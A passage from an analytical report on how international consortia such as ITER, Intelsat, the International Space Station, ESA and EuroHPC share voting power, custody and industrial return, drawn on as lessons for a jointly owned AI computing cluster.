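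The count treats every possible split among the members as equally likely, but real governments bargain and often agree. The count is therefore useful for comparing the rules, but not for estimating how often a consortium would fail to reach a decision.

Unanimity suits a small group with similar aims, such as Urenco's three governments. It becomes harder to reach with each new member, and E could demand favours in return for its vote, which the other four need.

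With one vote per state, C, D and E could commit the group to spending even though they pay only a quarter of the cost. A would probably refuse to join on those terms unless it could leave easily or the group had little power over spending. CERN's largest payers accept equal votes, but they can withdraw, and the physics they pay for is public.

The simple weighted vote has a low risk of deadlock only because A decides everything. The other four pay 45% of the cost but cannot change the result even if they all vote together. Before 1973, the United States could likewise decide ordinary matters at Intelsat alone.

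Under the double majority, A needs two partners to pass a proposal, but it can still block one alone because the others have only 45% of the votes. The override removes that veto when all four other members agree. A large payer might accept this, since it needs only one ally to block a proposal it dislikes. Under every other rule in the table except one state, one vote, A can block proposals alone.

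The risk of deadlock also depends on what happens when the members fail to agree. If members must vote to switch off a running machine, a demanding voting rule makes it more likely to stay on, but if its permission to run expires every few months unless they vote to renew it, the same rule makes it more likely to be switched off. The founders of an AI cluster could, for example, make each large training run stop at set points unless a double majority voted to continue, though a few members could then halt a harmless run.

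### How ITER votes

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor at Cadarache in southern France, combines several of these rules. Its members are China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) set out draft voting weights that give Euratom the most votes, but fewer than its payments would justify:

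| Member | Share of construction cost | Votes during construction | Share of operating cost | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 5/11 | 3 | 34% | 6 |
| Japan and the United States | 1/11 each | 1 each | 13% each | 3 each |
| China, India, South Korea and Russia | 1/11 each | 1 each | 10% each | 2 each |
| Needed to pass | | 6 of 9 | | 11 of 20, from at least four members |

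During construction, Euratom needs three partners to pass a proposal and one to block it. Euratom pays almost half the cost, but the other six members can outvote it if they all agree.

During operation, the rule becomes a double majority of at least 11 votes and four members. Euratom, Japan and the United States have 12 votes between them but still need a fourth member. China, India, South Korea and Russia have only eight votes, but together they can block a proposal because only three other members could support it. Without Euratom, a proposal needs at least five of the other six members.

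These weights apply only when the members cannot reach consensus, and not to the most sensitive matters. The treaty, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), requires unanimity to:

- appoint the director-general;
- set the total budget or change how the members share the cost;
- admit a member or recommend an amendment;
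- adopt a policy on peaceful use and non-proliferation;
- change the voting weights.

ITER's annual budget does not need unanimous approval. Once all seven members have agreed on a total, no single member can stop the work by refusing to approve a year's spending. ITER is therefore less prone to deadlock than if every decision had to be unanimous, but every member still has a veto if there is a large cost overrun.

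ITER also gives the host's side a veto over some council decisions. The reactor must follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation and licensing, and decisions on these subjects need Euratom's agreement. The other members therefore cannot vote to run the reactor in a way that France considers illegal. The rule is reasonable because the host government has to protect people living nearby, but a host could misuse it to delay work for other reasons.

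### Satellites without a host

Intelsat's headquarters were in Washington, but its most valuable property was its satellites, which were in orbit, where a member that lost a vote could not send soldiers to seize them. The United States still had more physical control than its allies, because an American company operated the satellites and American rockets launched them. It could have redirected the satellites or switched them off by seizing the control equipment, but it would still have needed other countries to complete most international calls, because they usually owned the earth station at the other end.

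The 1973 reforms could therefore take votes and management away from the United States without taking any buildings from it. But an AI cluster's chips are all in one country. If its members adopted Intelsat's board rule, a host with 40% of the votes could be outvoted on whether to stop a training run and still keep the chips running, unless the other members controlled something the run needed.

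## What does mutual dependence add on the International Space Station?

The two largest members of the International Space Station each control something the other needs. Russian engines keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels produce most of its electricity. Neither country could run the station alone, so neither would gain much by trying to take it over. They have kept operating it together since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But dependence restrains a member only if it wants the station to keep working, and American companies have built substitutes for some of what Russia supplies.

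### What each side supplies

The station orbits about 400 kilometres up, where a trace of atmosphere slows it. It gradually sinks, so engines have to push it back up, a manoeuvre called a reboost. The station must also keep the right orientation, or its solar panels will turn away from the sun. American gyroscopes, which contain heavy spinning wheels, usually hold it steady without burning fuel. They can absorb only a limited amount of turning force, so Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit or a spacecraft docks.

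NASA's *The International Space Station*, a guide last updated in July 2024, describes most of these dependences:

| Function | Main supplier | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Reboost | Russia | American cargo ships, in part |
| Orientation | American gyroscopes and Russian thrusters | None for the thrusters |
| Electricity | United States | Russian solar panels, in part |
| Communications | American relay satellites | Russian satellites and ground stations, with gaps |
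| Oxygen and removal of carbon dioxide | Both, each in its own segment | The other side's system, for a smaller crew |
| Crew transport | Both | The other side's spacecraft |
| Cargo | Both | The other side's spacecraft, except for Russian thruster fuel |

The two sides also depend on each other's skills. NASA and its Russian counterpart, Roscosmos, do not train their crews to run each other's segments without help, so at least one American and one Russian must always be on board. Controllers in Houston command the American segment, and controllers in Moscow command the Russian one. Separating the segments would be very hard because they have many connections and share software, and because the station's altitude and orientation would have to be controlled throughout.

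A fault on one side can quickly endanger the other. In July 2021 the thrusters of a newly docked Russian module fired by mistake and turned the station about one and a half times. Other Russian thrusters had to stop the rotation.

### How the dependence arose

The United States first planned the station with Europe, Japan and Canada, and invited Russia to join in December 1993. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Russian Segment*, Russia's involvement began with NASA's search for an emergency escape craft. In WNYC's *Russia's war in Ukraine is threatening an outpost of cooperation in space*, the space policy scholar Mariel Borowitz says the joint programme also kept Russian rocket scientists employed during a period of instability. The former astronaut Scott Kelly adds that NASA saved money by relying entirely on Russia for some functions.

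The founders therefore chose some of the dependence, but they also planned backups that later disappeared. The agreement they signed in 1998 lists both European and Russian craft for raising the station's orbit. American space shuttles also raised it until 2011, and European cargo ships did until 2015, when Europe ended their programme.

The American government decided to retire the shuttles after *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew. No replacement was ready when they stopped flying in 2011, so NASA had to buy seats on Russia's Soyuz until 2020. Russia's monopoly on crew transport resulted from an accident and a slow replacement programme, not from the station's design.

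### The 1998 agreement

Fifteen governments signed the agreement in January 1998. The 11 European governments act as one partner, alongside the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada. The agreement took effect between the United States and Russia in March 2001, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register. Crews had already been living on the station for months by then.

The space station treaty creates no organisation to own the station (English text in Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie*, 1998). Under Articles 5 and 6, each partner owns the parts it provides, registers them and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own citizens on board. The station therefore has no host state, but each partner has legal control of its part and some physical control through its own mission control.

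Article 7 puts the United States in charge of overall management and coordination, with consensus as the goal. NASA's separate memoranda with each of the other agencies set out how to decide when consensus fails. NASA's lead role does not include running the other partners' modules.

Article 9 also lets each partner judge whether a proposed use of its own modules is peaceful, though a partner cannot use this power to deny the others shared resources such as electricity. The others can ask for talks about a proposed use, but they can take the matter to arbitration only if that partner agrees. The agreement therefore gives weak protection against unilateral use.

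A government can withdraw on a year's notice, and the partners must then try to agree on the terms of its withdrawal. Article 28 is much stricter for Canada, which supplied the station's robotic arm. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment, and hand over any drawings, software, spare parts and tools that NASA requests. The United States must compensate Canada for what it takes over. No similar rule applies to Russia, which would still own its engines if it left, although the station needs them at least as much as it needs the arm.

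### Barter

Under the agreement, partners should exchange as little money as possible, so they cover many of their shared costs with equipment and services. They can also barter or sell their rights to use the station. Europe and Japan, for example, gave up almost half of the use of their laboratories because these needed power, cooling and other services from the rest of the station. Europe keeps 51% of the use of its laboratory, Columbus, while NASA gets 46.7% and Canada 2.3%, according to the encyclopedia article *Politics of the International Space Station*. Japan's laboratory is divided in the same proportions.

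Ongoing barter partly enforces itself, because if one partner stops delivering, the others can soon stop supplying it. Iran had no such protection in the Eurodif dispute, since it had already lent France a billion dollars when the two sides fell out.

### Russia's threats

In 2014 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia over Crimea. Dmitry Rogozin, then a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that Americans could use a trampoline to reach the station. NASA had no way to send people there except on Russian spacecraft, but Russia continued to sell it seats.

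Rogozin was head of Roscosmos when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. He asked who would save the station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation, and later demanded an end to sanctions. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, announced that Russia would leave the project "after 2024".

In the same month, the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, an exchange known as seat swaps. Russia stayed in the project, and in 2023 its government approved operations until 2028, according to Interfax's *Russia's foreign partners in ISS project extend station's operations until 2030* (2026).

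Rogozin could have done great damage by withholding Russian engines, but Russia would also have lost its own segment, and it had no other station to send cosmonauts to. The United States was in a similar position, which helps explain why its sanctions did not end cooperation on the station.

### A broken launch pad and a leaking tunnel

An accident can also prevent a partner from supplying its part. On 27 November 2025, a service platform at Site 31 in Baikonur, Kazakhstan, collapsed into the trench below the pad about ten seconds after a Soyuz took off. The crew reached the station safely, but Russia had to cancel a cargo flight planned for December, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Russia's only pad for crew launches suffers major damage in 2025*.

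Russia had no other pad that could send crews or cargo to the station. The news site NASASpaceflight (2025) explained that Plesetsk was at the wrong latitude, Vostochny was not certified for crews, and Baikonur's older pad had become a museum exhibit. *Russia’s Launch Pad Damaged After Soyuz MS-28 Launch* (2025) reported early estimates that the repair would take up to two years.

Soyuz crew launches resumed after less than eight months, when a Soyuz carrying two Russians and an American left Site 31 on 14 July 2026. In February, the American company SpaceX had taken a Russian cosmonaut to the station in its Crew Dragon capsule. Between 2011 and 2020, an accident that grounded every Soyuz would have left no partner able to send up a new crew. Dependence on a single supplier may discourage quarrels, but it also exposes the station to that supplier's accidents.

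The agencies have also disagreed over air leaks in a tunnel at the end of the Russian segment. Roscosmos found the first leaks in 2019 and has repeatedly sealed them. On 5 June 2026 it planned a bigger repair that involved cutting a bracket. NASA thought this could put the structure at greater risk and ordered five of the seven people on board, including one Russian, to shelter in a Crew Dragon. Two cosmonauts stayed behind to do the work. Roscosmos then postponed the repair to collect more data, a decision NASA welcomed, according to *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter Due to Russian Segment Air* (2026).

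The tunnel belongs to Russia, so Roscosmos could plan a repair that NASA, its main partner, considered risky. NASA had a means of escape but no clear right to forbid the work. It is not known whether the order to shelter influenced the postponement. The agencies still disagree about how serious the leaks are, and they close a hatch between the segments whenever anyone opens the tunnel.

### American substitutes

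Crew Dragon began carrying astronauts in 2020 and ended NASA's need to buy Soyuz seats. NASA and Roscosmos still swap seats because each needs the other's specialists on board. Without the swaps, grounding one side's spacecraft could leave its segment of the station without anyone trained to run it.

Substitutes for Russian reboosts arrived more gradually. The American cargo ship Cygnus raised the station's orbit in 2022, but it carried too little fuel for long-term use and relied on Russian thrusters to control the station's orientation during the manoeuvre. SpaceX's cargo Dragon first performed a reboost in 2024. Another Dragon, which arrived in August 2025, carried extra engines and fuel for a series of reboosts. The United States can therefore do more of the reboosting than NASA's 2024 guide suggests, but it has not replaced every function of the Russian thrusters.

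NASA will also need Russia when it retires the station. NASA has hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will push the station into a remote part of the ocean. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Russian segment is to help lower the station from 2028, before that vehicle arrives. At the time of the report, NASA and Roscosmos were still settling how much support Russia would provide.

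In March 2026 NASA proposed a new module with its own propulsion. It could attach to the station, receive two commercial modules and later leave with them as a separate station. That would let the United States keep astronauts in orbit without Russian engines. Russia is also planning its own station.

### The partnership in late 2026

In July 2026 Roscosmos head Dmitry Bakanov said Russia would help run the station until 2030, the date the other partners had already accepted. Behind the Black's *Russia agrees to extend ISS partnership through 2030* notes that this was an agreement in principle, with no date for signing a formal one. On 28 October Bakanov said the seat swaps would also continue until 2030, as the Americans had requested. Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* adds that Russia was discussing an extension of the station's life to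 2032.

The Moscow radio station Говорит Москва reported in *NASA подтвердило продление соглашения с «Роскосмосом» о перекрёстных полётах на МКС* that a NASA spokesman confirmed the seat swaps in November and said no technical difficulty would prevent operations after 2030. NASA plans to decide in 2027 whether to keep the 2030 retirement date.

### Why the partnership survived

Technical dependence explains why neither side could quickly exclude the other, but not why both wanted the station to continue. A government that no longer cared about the station could have used the same dependence to shut it down.

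The station had cost about $150 billion when CBS News published *International Space Station background*. The partners cannot recover that money, so it is not a good reason to stay, although governments often find it hard to abandon an expensive project. Future benefits are a better reason. Russia paid about 10% of the programme's cost for access to about 30% of the station's resources, according to the 2015 estimates that RussianSpaceWeb cites. It would have struggled to get as much for its money elsewhere.

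Prestige probably gave both governments a reason to have a station, though not to share one with a rival. A 2017 US law calls for an unbroken ability to keep people in low orbit. If Russia had left before building a replacement, it would have had no station for the first time in decades, while China had its own.

The station was easier to share because it has little military value. It produces no weapons material, and a partner that seized another's laboratory would gain little military power. The United States would have been much less willing to depend on Russia for a facility that could change the balance of power between them.

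Low military value did not save other joint projects, however. Plans for Russia to join NASA's Artemis lunar programme fell apart, and Roscosmos turned to China, according to ABC News' *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch* (2026). CERN also ended its cooperation agreement with Russia, despite the laboratory's prestige and decades of shared work. Neither Artemis nor CERN needed Russia to keep operating. The comparison with the space station is imperfect because European governments, not the United States, decided the CERN case. Still, it suggests that technical dependence helped keep the station partnership going.

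### When dependence restrains a member

If one member stops supplying a part, the others can manage without it for a while. The supplier has a strong hold over them only if replacing the part would take longer than that. Dependence restrains both sides only if each has such a hold over the other.

In 2011 NASA could have managed without new Soyuz flights for roughly six months, the usual length of a crew's stay, but an American replacement took nine years to enter service. Russia has lost most of that leverage since the replacement began flying in 2020. The station would probably take a year or more to fall without reboosts, and American cargo ships can now provide some of them. Russia has more leverage through the thrusters that help control the station's orientation, because the station could lose that control much sooner and NASA has no full replacement. The United States has leverage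 too, because the Russian segment would immediately lose some of its electricity if the Americans stopped supplying it.

Even strong mutual dependence protects only the shared facility. It did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine or the United States from imposing sanctions. It would also not restrain a government that was willing to lose the station or had quietly finished its own substitute.

The founders of an AI cluster could try to copy the station's mutual dependence by giving members control of different essential parts. Chips would be a poor choice, because they keep working long after their supplier stops deliveries. Members other than the host would need to control something whose loss would stop the cluster within days and which the host would need months or years to replace.

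## Why do states pay for facilities they do not host?

A country that hosts a shared facility gets economic benefits as well as custody. Local firms do much of the building, local people work there, and the skills they acquire stay in the country. Eurodif, for example, brought France orders, and CERN brought it wages and contracts.

States that do not host a facility often pay for much of it and want something in return. Eurodif's shareholders wanted enriched uranium. But CERN shares its results with everyone, and a fusion reactor that sells electricity is decades away, so governments in such projects usually ask for contracts, the chance to make components, or time on the instruments. Contracts and component work also teach members how to build the facility, which is useful in astronomy but dangerous in uranium enrichment.

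### Contracts in proportion to payments

The European Space Agency (ESA), which develops rockets and satellites for 23 member states, has a formal system for sharing out work. Under juste retour, also called geographical return, firms in each member state receive contracts in proportion to what their government pays. The rules are in an annex to ESA's founding convention, which the Japanese space agency has published in English as JAXA's *Annex V*. They define a return coefficient:

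**return coefficient = share of the weighted value of all contracts ÷ share of all contributions**

The European Space Agency (ESA) calculates a return coefficient for each member, which is the member's share of contracts divided by its share of contributions. Ideally, this is 1. ESA weights contracts by their technological interest, so if two members contribute equally, one whose firms only construct buildings scores lower than one whose firms earn the same amount from designing instruments.

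Suppose a member pays €100 million of ESA's €1 billion budget, or 10%. ESA keeps some of the money for its own costs and places contracts with a total weighted value of €800 million. The member's firms win €32 million of work on instruments, which counts in full, and €48 million of routine construction, which counts for half in this example. The weighted value of their contracts is €56 million, or 7% of the total, so the coefficient is 7% divided by 10%, or 0.7.

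The convention lets ESA's Council set the minimum coefficient at 0.8 or higher. This member would need 8% of the weighted contracts to reach 0.8, so €8 million of weighted work would have to move from other countries' firms to its own. Formal reviews take place every three years. If a member is below the minimum, ESA's director general must propose ways to correct the imbalance within a year under the normal contract rules. If that fails, the director general must propose measures that override those rules.

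Even a coefficient of 1 would not give the member all its money back, because the coefficient compares its share of contracts with its share of contributions, and the contracts do not include what ESA spends on itself. With 10% of the contracts, the member would get work worth about €80 million for its €100 million. The UK Space Agency's *Evaluating the benefits of the UK’s investments in the European Space Agency* (2025) wrongly interprets Britain's coefficient of 0.99 as 99 cents back for every euro.

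ESA applies the principle to each programme as well as overall. According to ESA, about 20% of members' funding is for mandatory activities, to which each member contributes based on its GDP. The other 80% is for optional programmes, which members choose to join. Extra work in one programme cannot make up for too little in another. Companies must therefore choose partners partly by nationality, and some invitations to bid name the countries whose firms may take part. ESA also audits companies, particularly subsidiaries, to check where they do the work.

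ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* gives 0.98 as an example of the geo-return target that members have used since 1997. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that in practice members get roughly 0.9 to 0.95 over five years.

### Does return bring in money?

At ESA's latest funding round, in Bremen in November 2025, governments committed €22.3 billion, 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation (ESA, 2025). The money covers three years of optional programmes and five of mandatory activities. Ministers will meet again in Rome on 15 December 2026, but ESA (2026) expects them to work within existing budgets and prepare for the next big financial decisions in 2028.

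ESA's list of pledges, *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), suggests that governments treat optional programmes partly as industrial investments. Poland pledged €55 million to the first phase of a new Earth observation programme for security, more than France, Germany and Italy together. ESA has also agreed to study a new centre in Poland for security and dual-use applications. Spain is paying the full €325 million for another part of the programme. A government that pays for a whole project can expect its own industry to do nearly all the work, so the project is multinational mainly in its management. Meanwhile, pledges to ESA's exploration programme fell almost €800 million short of the planned €3.8 billion.

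The industry association Eurospace argues in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* that juste retour made the European space industry possible and now guarantees public funding that would be hard to replace. The Bremen total is consistent with this, but governments had other reasons to spend more, including security. Britain is a counterexample because it had almost reached a full return by the end of 2024, yet its contribution was among those that shrank most in Bremen, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025).

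Contracts can benefit a country beyond the money they bring in. The study for the UK Space Agency estimated that £1 million of ESA contract funding raised a firm's employment by an average of 3.3% and its research spending by 6.6%. The effect on research spending peaked after four years and was gone after ten. The study reports a direct economic return of £7.49 for each pound Britain contributed, but its totals of £7.0 billion in benefits and £2.44 billion in costs imply only £2.87 per pound. Most people consulted for the study thought they could not have achieved the same results without ESA, though many of them had an interest in continued funding.

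### Paying in components

An in-kind contribution is a share that a member provides as components or services instead of money. ITER, the fusion reactor in southern France, relies on in-kind contributions more than most projects. Members supply about 90% of the machine this way, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Europe, as the host, covers almost half the construction cost.

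Each ITER member has an agency that orders components from its own industry, so most of the money is spent domestically. The United States spent more than $2.9 billion on ITER between 2007 and 2023, including research, design and manufacturing for 12 of the machine's systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. US ITER's *Project Update* (2026) reports that American companies, universities and laboratories have received over $1.5 billion of the US spending.

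ITER's members had paid about €1.8 billion in cash by the end of 2024, according to the accounts of the ITER Organization (2025). Europe had paid €657 million of this, Japan €358 million and the United States €110 million. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, writes that members contribute very little money, which is true only in comparison with the components they supply.

ITER credits each component at a value agreed in advance, in the project's own unit of account. If a component costs more than that to make, the member responsible pays the difference. This protects the other members from the overrun, but it makes the project's true cost hard to know, because much of the spending is in seven separate budgets.

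Several ITER members make the same kind of component. Europe and South Korea both make sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the hot fuel. Europe and Japan both made the large magnet coils around it, and six members made superconductors for the magnets. A single factory would have made each unit faster and more cheaply than the last. But members had joined partly to learn how to build fusion reactors, and none wanted to leave the hardest parts entirely to others.

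The ITER treaty also requires members to share inventions. A member may own what it invents while working on ITER, but must license it to the others free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them terms at least as good as those it gives to outsiders. Members still want to make components themselves, because a licence alone does not give their firms practical skills such as welding a vacuum vessel.

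### ITER's delays

When the members signed the treaty in 2006, they expected ITER to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. In June 2024 the project announced a new schedule. NucNet gives 2035 for initial operation. *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?* (in the newsletter The Fusion Report, 2026) gives 2034 for first plasma and 2039 for operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel that future power stations would probably use, and puts the added cost at about €5 billion.

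ITER has kept to the new schedule so far. Workers installed the fifth of the vacuum vessel's nine sectors in May 2026 and the last module of the central magnet in June, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from dividing the work. Barabaschi (2025), ITER's director-general, mentions repairs to joints on the vacuum vessel and to cooling pipes on the thermal shield. Nuclear Engineering International attributes past delays to the pandemic and technical problems. Dividing the work probably made the technical problems worse, because vacuum vessel sectors from factories on two continents have to fit together precisely, and ITER's managers do not directly employ the firms that make them. But nobody had built components like these this large before, so a single supplier would have made mistakes too. A second supplier can also save time. Europe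 was to make seven of the nine sectors, but South Korea took over two when Europe's work fell behind.

The effect on cost is clearer, because two sets of factories, tools and tests for one type of component cost more than one set.

### Softer forms of return

CERN normally buys equipment from the cheapest bidder that meets its specification. It does not promise each member a fixed share of its contracts, but it gives some help to firms from members that have received too little work. If such a firm's bid is no more than 20% above the lowest, CERN can let it match the lowest price and take the contract. For example, if a firm from a well-rewarded country bids €1 million and one from an under-rewarded country bids €1.15 million, the second can win by cutting its price to €1 million.

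This rule costs CERN little, since it still pays the lowest price. However, it doesn't help a country without a competitive firm, and it may make the original low bidder less willing to bid again. CERN can offer a weaker guarantee than ESA partly because physicists from its member states can use the laboratory even if their countries' firms win no contracts.

Access to the facility can also be the main return on a state's investment. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in the Chilean desert, gives Chile 10% of the observing time for hosting it. The partners that built it divide the rest according to their investment, so Europe and North America each get 33.75% of the total and East Asia gets 22.5%. Astronomers compete for the time with research proposals, and those who win it normally have a year to work on their data before ALMA makes it public. A country can therefore benefit without making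 any part of the telescope, if its astronomers can write good proposals.

### Open tendering

The alternative to juste retour is to buy from whoever makes the best offer. Intelsat's 1973 treaty required this, and members could accept it because they also received telephone and television links. In a 2024 report on Europe's economy, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi recommended that ESA abolish juste retour. According to European Spaceflight, he argued that the policy made the space industry less efficient and too slow to respond to competitors.

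Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space*, agree that juste retour now fragments the industry and limits competition. They note that ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract, compared with 18 at NASA. Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft also fell from 21% in 2008 to 10% in 2023. These figures do not prove that juste retour is to blame, because SpaceX introduced reusable rockets during the same period and the United States accounts for more than 60% of the world's public spending on space, compared with Europe's 10%.

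Defenders of ESA's geographic return principle reply that governments would pay less if their firms lost the work. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, called the principle "very fundamental" after members reaffirmed it in December 2024. Des Dorides and colleagues accept that the principle has brought in significant funding and kept members together, so they recommend phasing in changes instead of abolishing it at once.

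One option is "fair contribution", which ESA planned to use in a competition for new rocket companies. Firms choose their partners freely, and governments adjust their payments after the winners are chosen. In the earlier example, the member whose firms won 7% of the work would pay about 7% of the cost instead of 10%. Other governments would have to cover the remaining €30 million, or the programme would shrink. The method removes national quotas from the bidding, but it works only if the countries whose firms win are willing to pay more.

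### Return in a sensitive facility

Juste retour would be much riskier for a facility with dangerous technology. ITER's members want many countries to learn how to make its components, whereas Urenco's governments restrict who can learn to make centrifuges. If Urenco had to give each new member a proportionate share of the work on rotors and bearings, it would spread the knowledge that its treaties and black-box transfers are meant to protect.

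A shared AI cluster could offer members less sensitive work, such as constructing buildings or supplying cooling and electrical equipment. This would create jobs and teach some skills without revealing how to train a frontier model. But it might not satisfy governments that joined to build up their own AI industries. They would gain the most from work on the training software, which would also be the hardest to keep secret.

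Members could instead receive computing time, as participants in Europe's shared supercomputers do. It is easier to divide than contracts, and members could use it without having custody of the chips or the shared model's weights. But a member could use its time to train a model for its own armed forces, so the others would need rules on permitted uses and some way to check what each member was running.

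## Which jointly owned AI clusters exist or have been proposed?

European countries jointly own supercomputers, and the EU wants companies to build much larger AI sites, which it calls gigafactories. No group of states appears to own a frontier AI cluster. Proposals for a jointly owned one differ mainly in who would hold the shares and what would restrain the United States, the most likely host.

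### EuroHPC and LUMI

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body based in Luxembourg. Its members are the EU, about 30 countries, and industry associations, which have no vote. EuroHPC buys supercomputers and entrusts each one to a computing centre in an EU country.

One of these machines, LUMI, opened in the Finnish town of Kajaani in 2022. It cost about €200 million, including several years of running costs. The EU paid about half, Finland about a quarter, and other European countries the rest. EuroHPC owns LUMI, but CSC, a company owned by the Finnish state and Finnish universities, has custody of it and runs it.

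LUMI's funders share its computing time in proportion to what they paid. EuroHPC allots the EU's half to users across Europe, and the participating countries divide the other half. Finland therefore gets about a quarter of the total time, although it hosts the whole machine.

EuroHPC's 2021 regulation (EUR-Lex) applies the same principle to newer machines. The EU's share of computing time matches its share of the cost, up to 50% on the largest machines and 35% on medium-sized ones. Paying commercial customers can use at most a fifth of the EU's time, and most other users must openly share what they learn.

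The regulation requires users to focus on civilian work but makes an exception for the EU. If the EU considers a case essential for its security and defence, EuroHPC's director must grant it direct access, on conditions the governing board has set in advance. The member countries have no similar exception for their own computing time. Urenco's founders left Britain's right to military use much less clear.

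The European Commission casts the EU's vote, which counts for half of the total. The board cannot do anything the EU opposes, but the EU also needs support from the countries:

| Decision | Support needed besides the EU's |
|---|---|
| Access rules for the EU's time, administrative budget, removal of a member that breaks its obligations | Half of the countries, with one vote each |
| Which machines to buy and where to put them | 55% of the EU countries, with 65% of their population |
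| Accepting a supplier's bid, or selling or handing over a machine | Countries that paid at least half of the countries' share |

A country that stays away from a vote in effect votes no, because the regulation counts absent members in the total.

EuroHPC bought LUMI under a 2018 regulation, parts of which still apply to it. If the 2021 rule on selling a machine applied to LUMI, Finland would nearly have a veto, because it paid about half of the countries' share. The EU and Finland together would be close to having enough votes to decide on a sale without anyone else.

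A member can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice. Countries that helped pay for a machine under the 2018 regulation keep their votes on decisions about that machine even if they are no longer members. This suited Switzerland, which had helped pay for LUMI but was outside the EU's research programmes when the new regulation took effect. Intelsat's members, by contrast, lost their votes as soon as they gave notice.

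### Could Finland take over LUMI?

Finnish staff run LUMI in a Finnish building, so Finland could physically seize it. Finland would then face stronger legal consequences than most hosts in earlier cases. Under EuroHPC's agreements with its computing centres, disputes go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The EU's protocol on immunities also covers EuroHPC, and bars national authorities from seizing its property without the court's permission. The court can fine a member state that ignores a judgment. Finland also depends on the EU for trade and funding, so its partners would have many ways to respond.

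Finland would gain little in any case. It already uses a quarter of LUMI, so it would get only the other three-quarters of an ageing machine. LUMI's roughly 12,000 AMD chips have the same combined peak speed at AI training arithmetic as fewer than 5,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the private cluster Colossus 2 has about 300 times LUMI's computing capacity.

A host can also acquire a EuroHPC machine lawfully. Under the 2021 rules, the board may transfer one of the largest machines to its host centre five years after the machine passes its tests, and the centre pays only the machine's remaining value. Once a centre has been chosen to host a large machine, the centre's country must normally wait five years before bidding for the next generation, which spreads custody among the members.

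EuroHPC shows that states can share computing time and the cost of chips without much trouble, but it is little evidence of whether a host state would follow the same rules if the machine held a model that could change the balance of military power.

Even EuroHPC's newer machines are small compared with private clusters. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which give it about a sixtieth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

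### The gigafactories in late 2026

In July 2026 EuroHPC invited bids to build and run up to seven AI gigafactories. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was firm. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the European Commission expects each site to need at least €4–5 billion in investment.

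Governments would mostly be customers of these sites. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC and several of its member countries will jointly buy computing time from the winning bidders. This gives investors guaranteed income. A state could still become a part-owner, because the law behind the scheme also allows direct contributions, and public bodies may join the bidding groups. An apparent draft of that law on EU Monitor, a legislative database, required the organisation representing each group to be headquartered in the EU and under European control.

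Bidding has been slow. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that EuroHPC had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the first of the call's two parts again, to 4 February 2027, but kept the 3 December deadline for the second. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that governments needed time to complete their budgets and commit money.

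Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton are bidding together for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

The second part of the call would support up to three projects. Each could receive up to €200 million from the EU in a first phase and up to €800 million more in a second, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. By the second phase, each would need at least four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful of Europe's "AI factories", which are public supercomputing centres that support AI developers.

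If JUPITER is the baseline, three to four times as many chips would be about 72,000 to 96,000. Each Nvidia Blackwell chip has the computing power of roughly two and a half H100s. A gigafactory with that many Blackwells would have an eighth to a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity, and all seven together would roughly match it. Newer chips would increase the gigafactories' capacity, but the largest private clusters will use them too.

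A government that only buys computing time has fewer rights than Iran had in Eurodif, since it holds no shares. If the host government requisitioned the site, the other customers could rely on their contracts and the EU's courts. Bidders may spread a gigafactory over several countries, which would limit what any one host could take.

The sites will also depend on American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The United States could therefore delay or limit the gigafactories while companies are building them, but would have less influence once the chips were installed.

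### A closed consortium and a "CERN for AI"

Most proposals for joint ownership are more ambitious and concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can.

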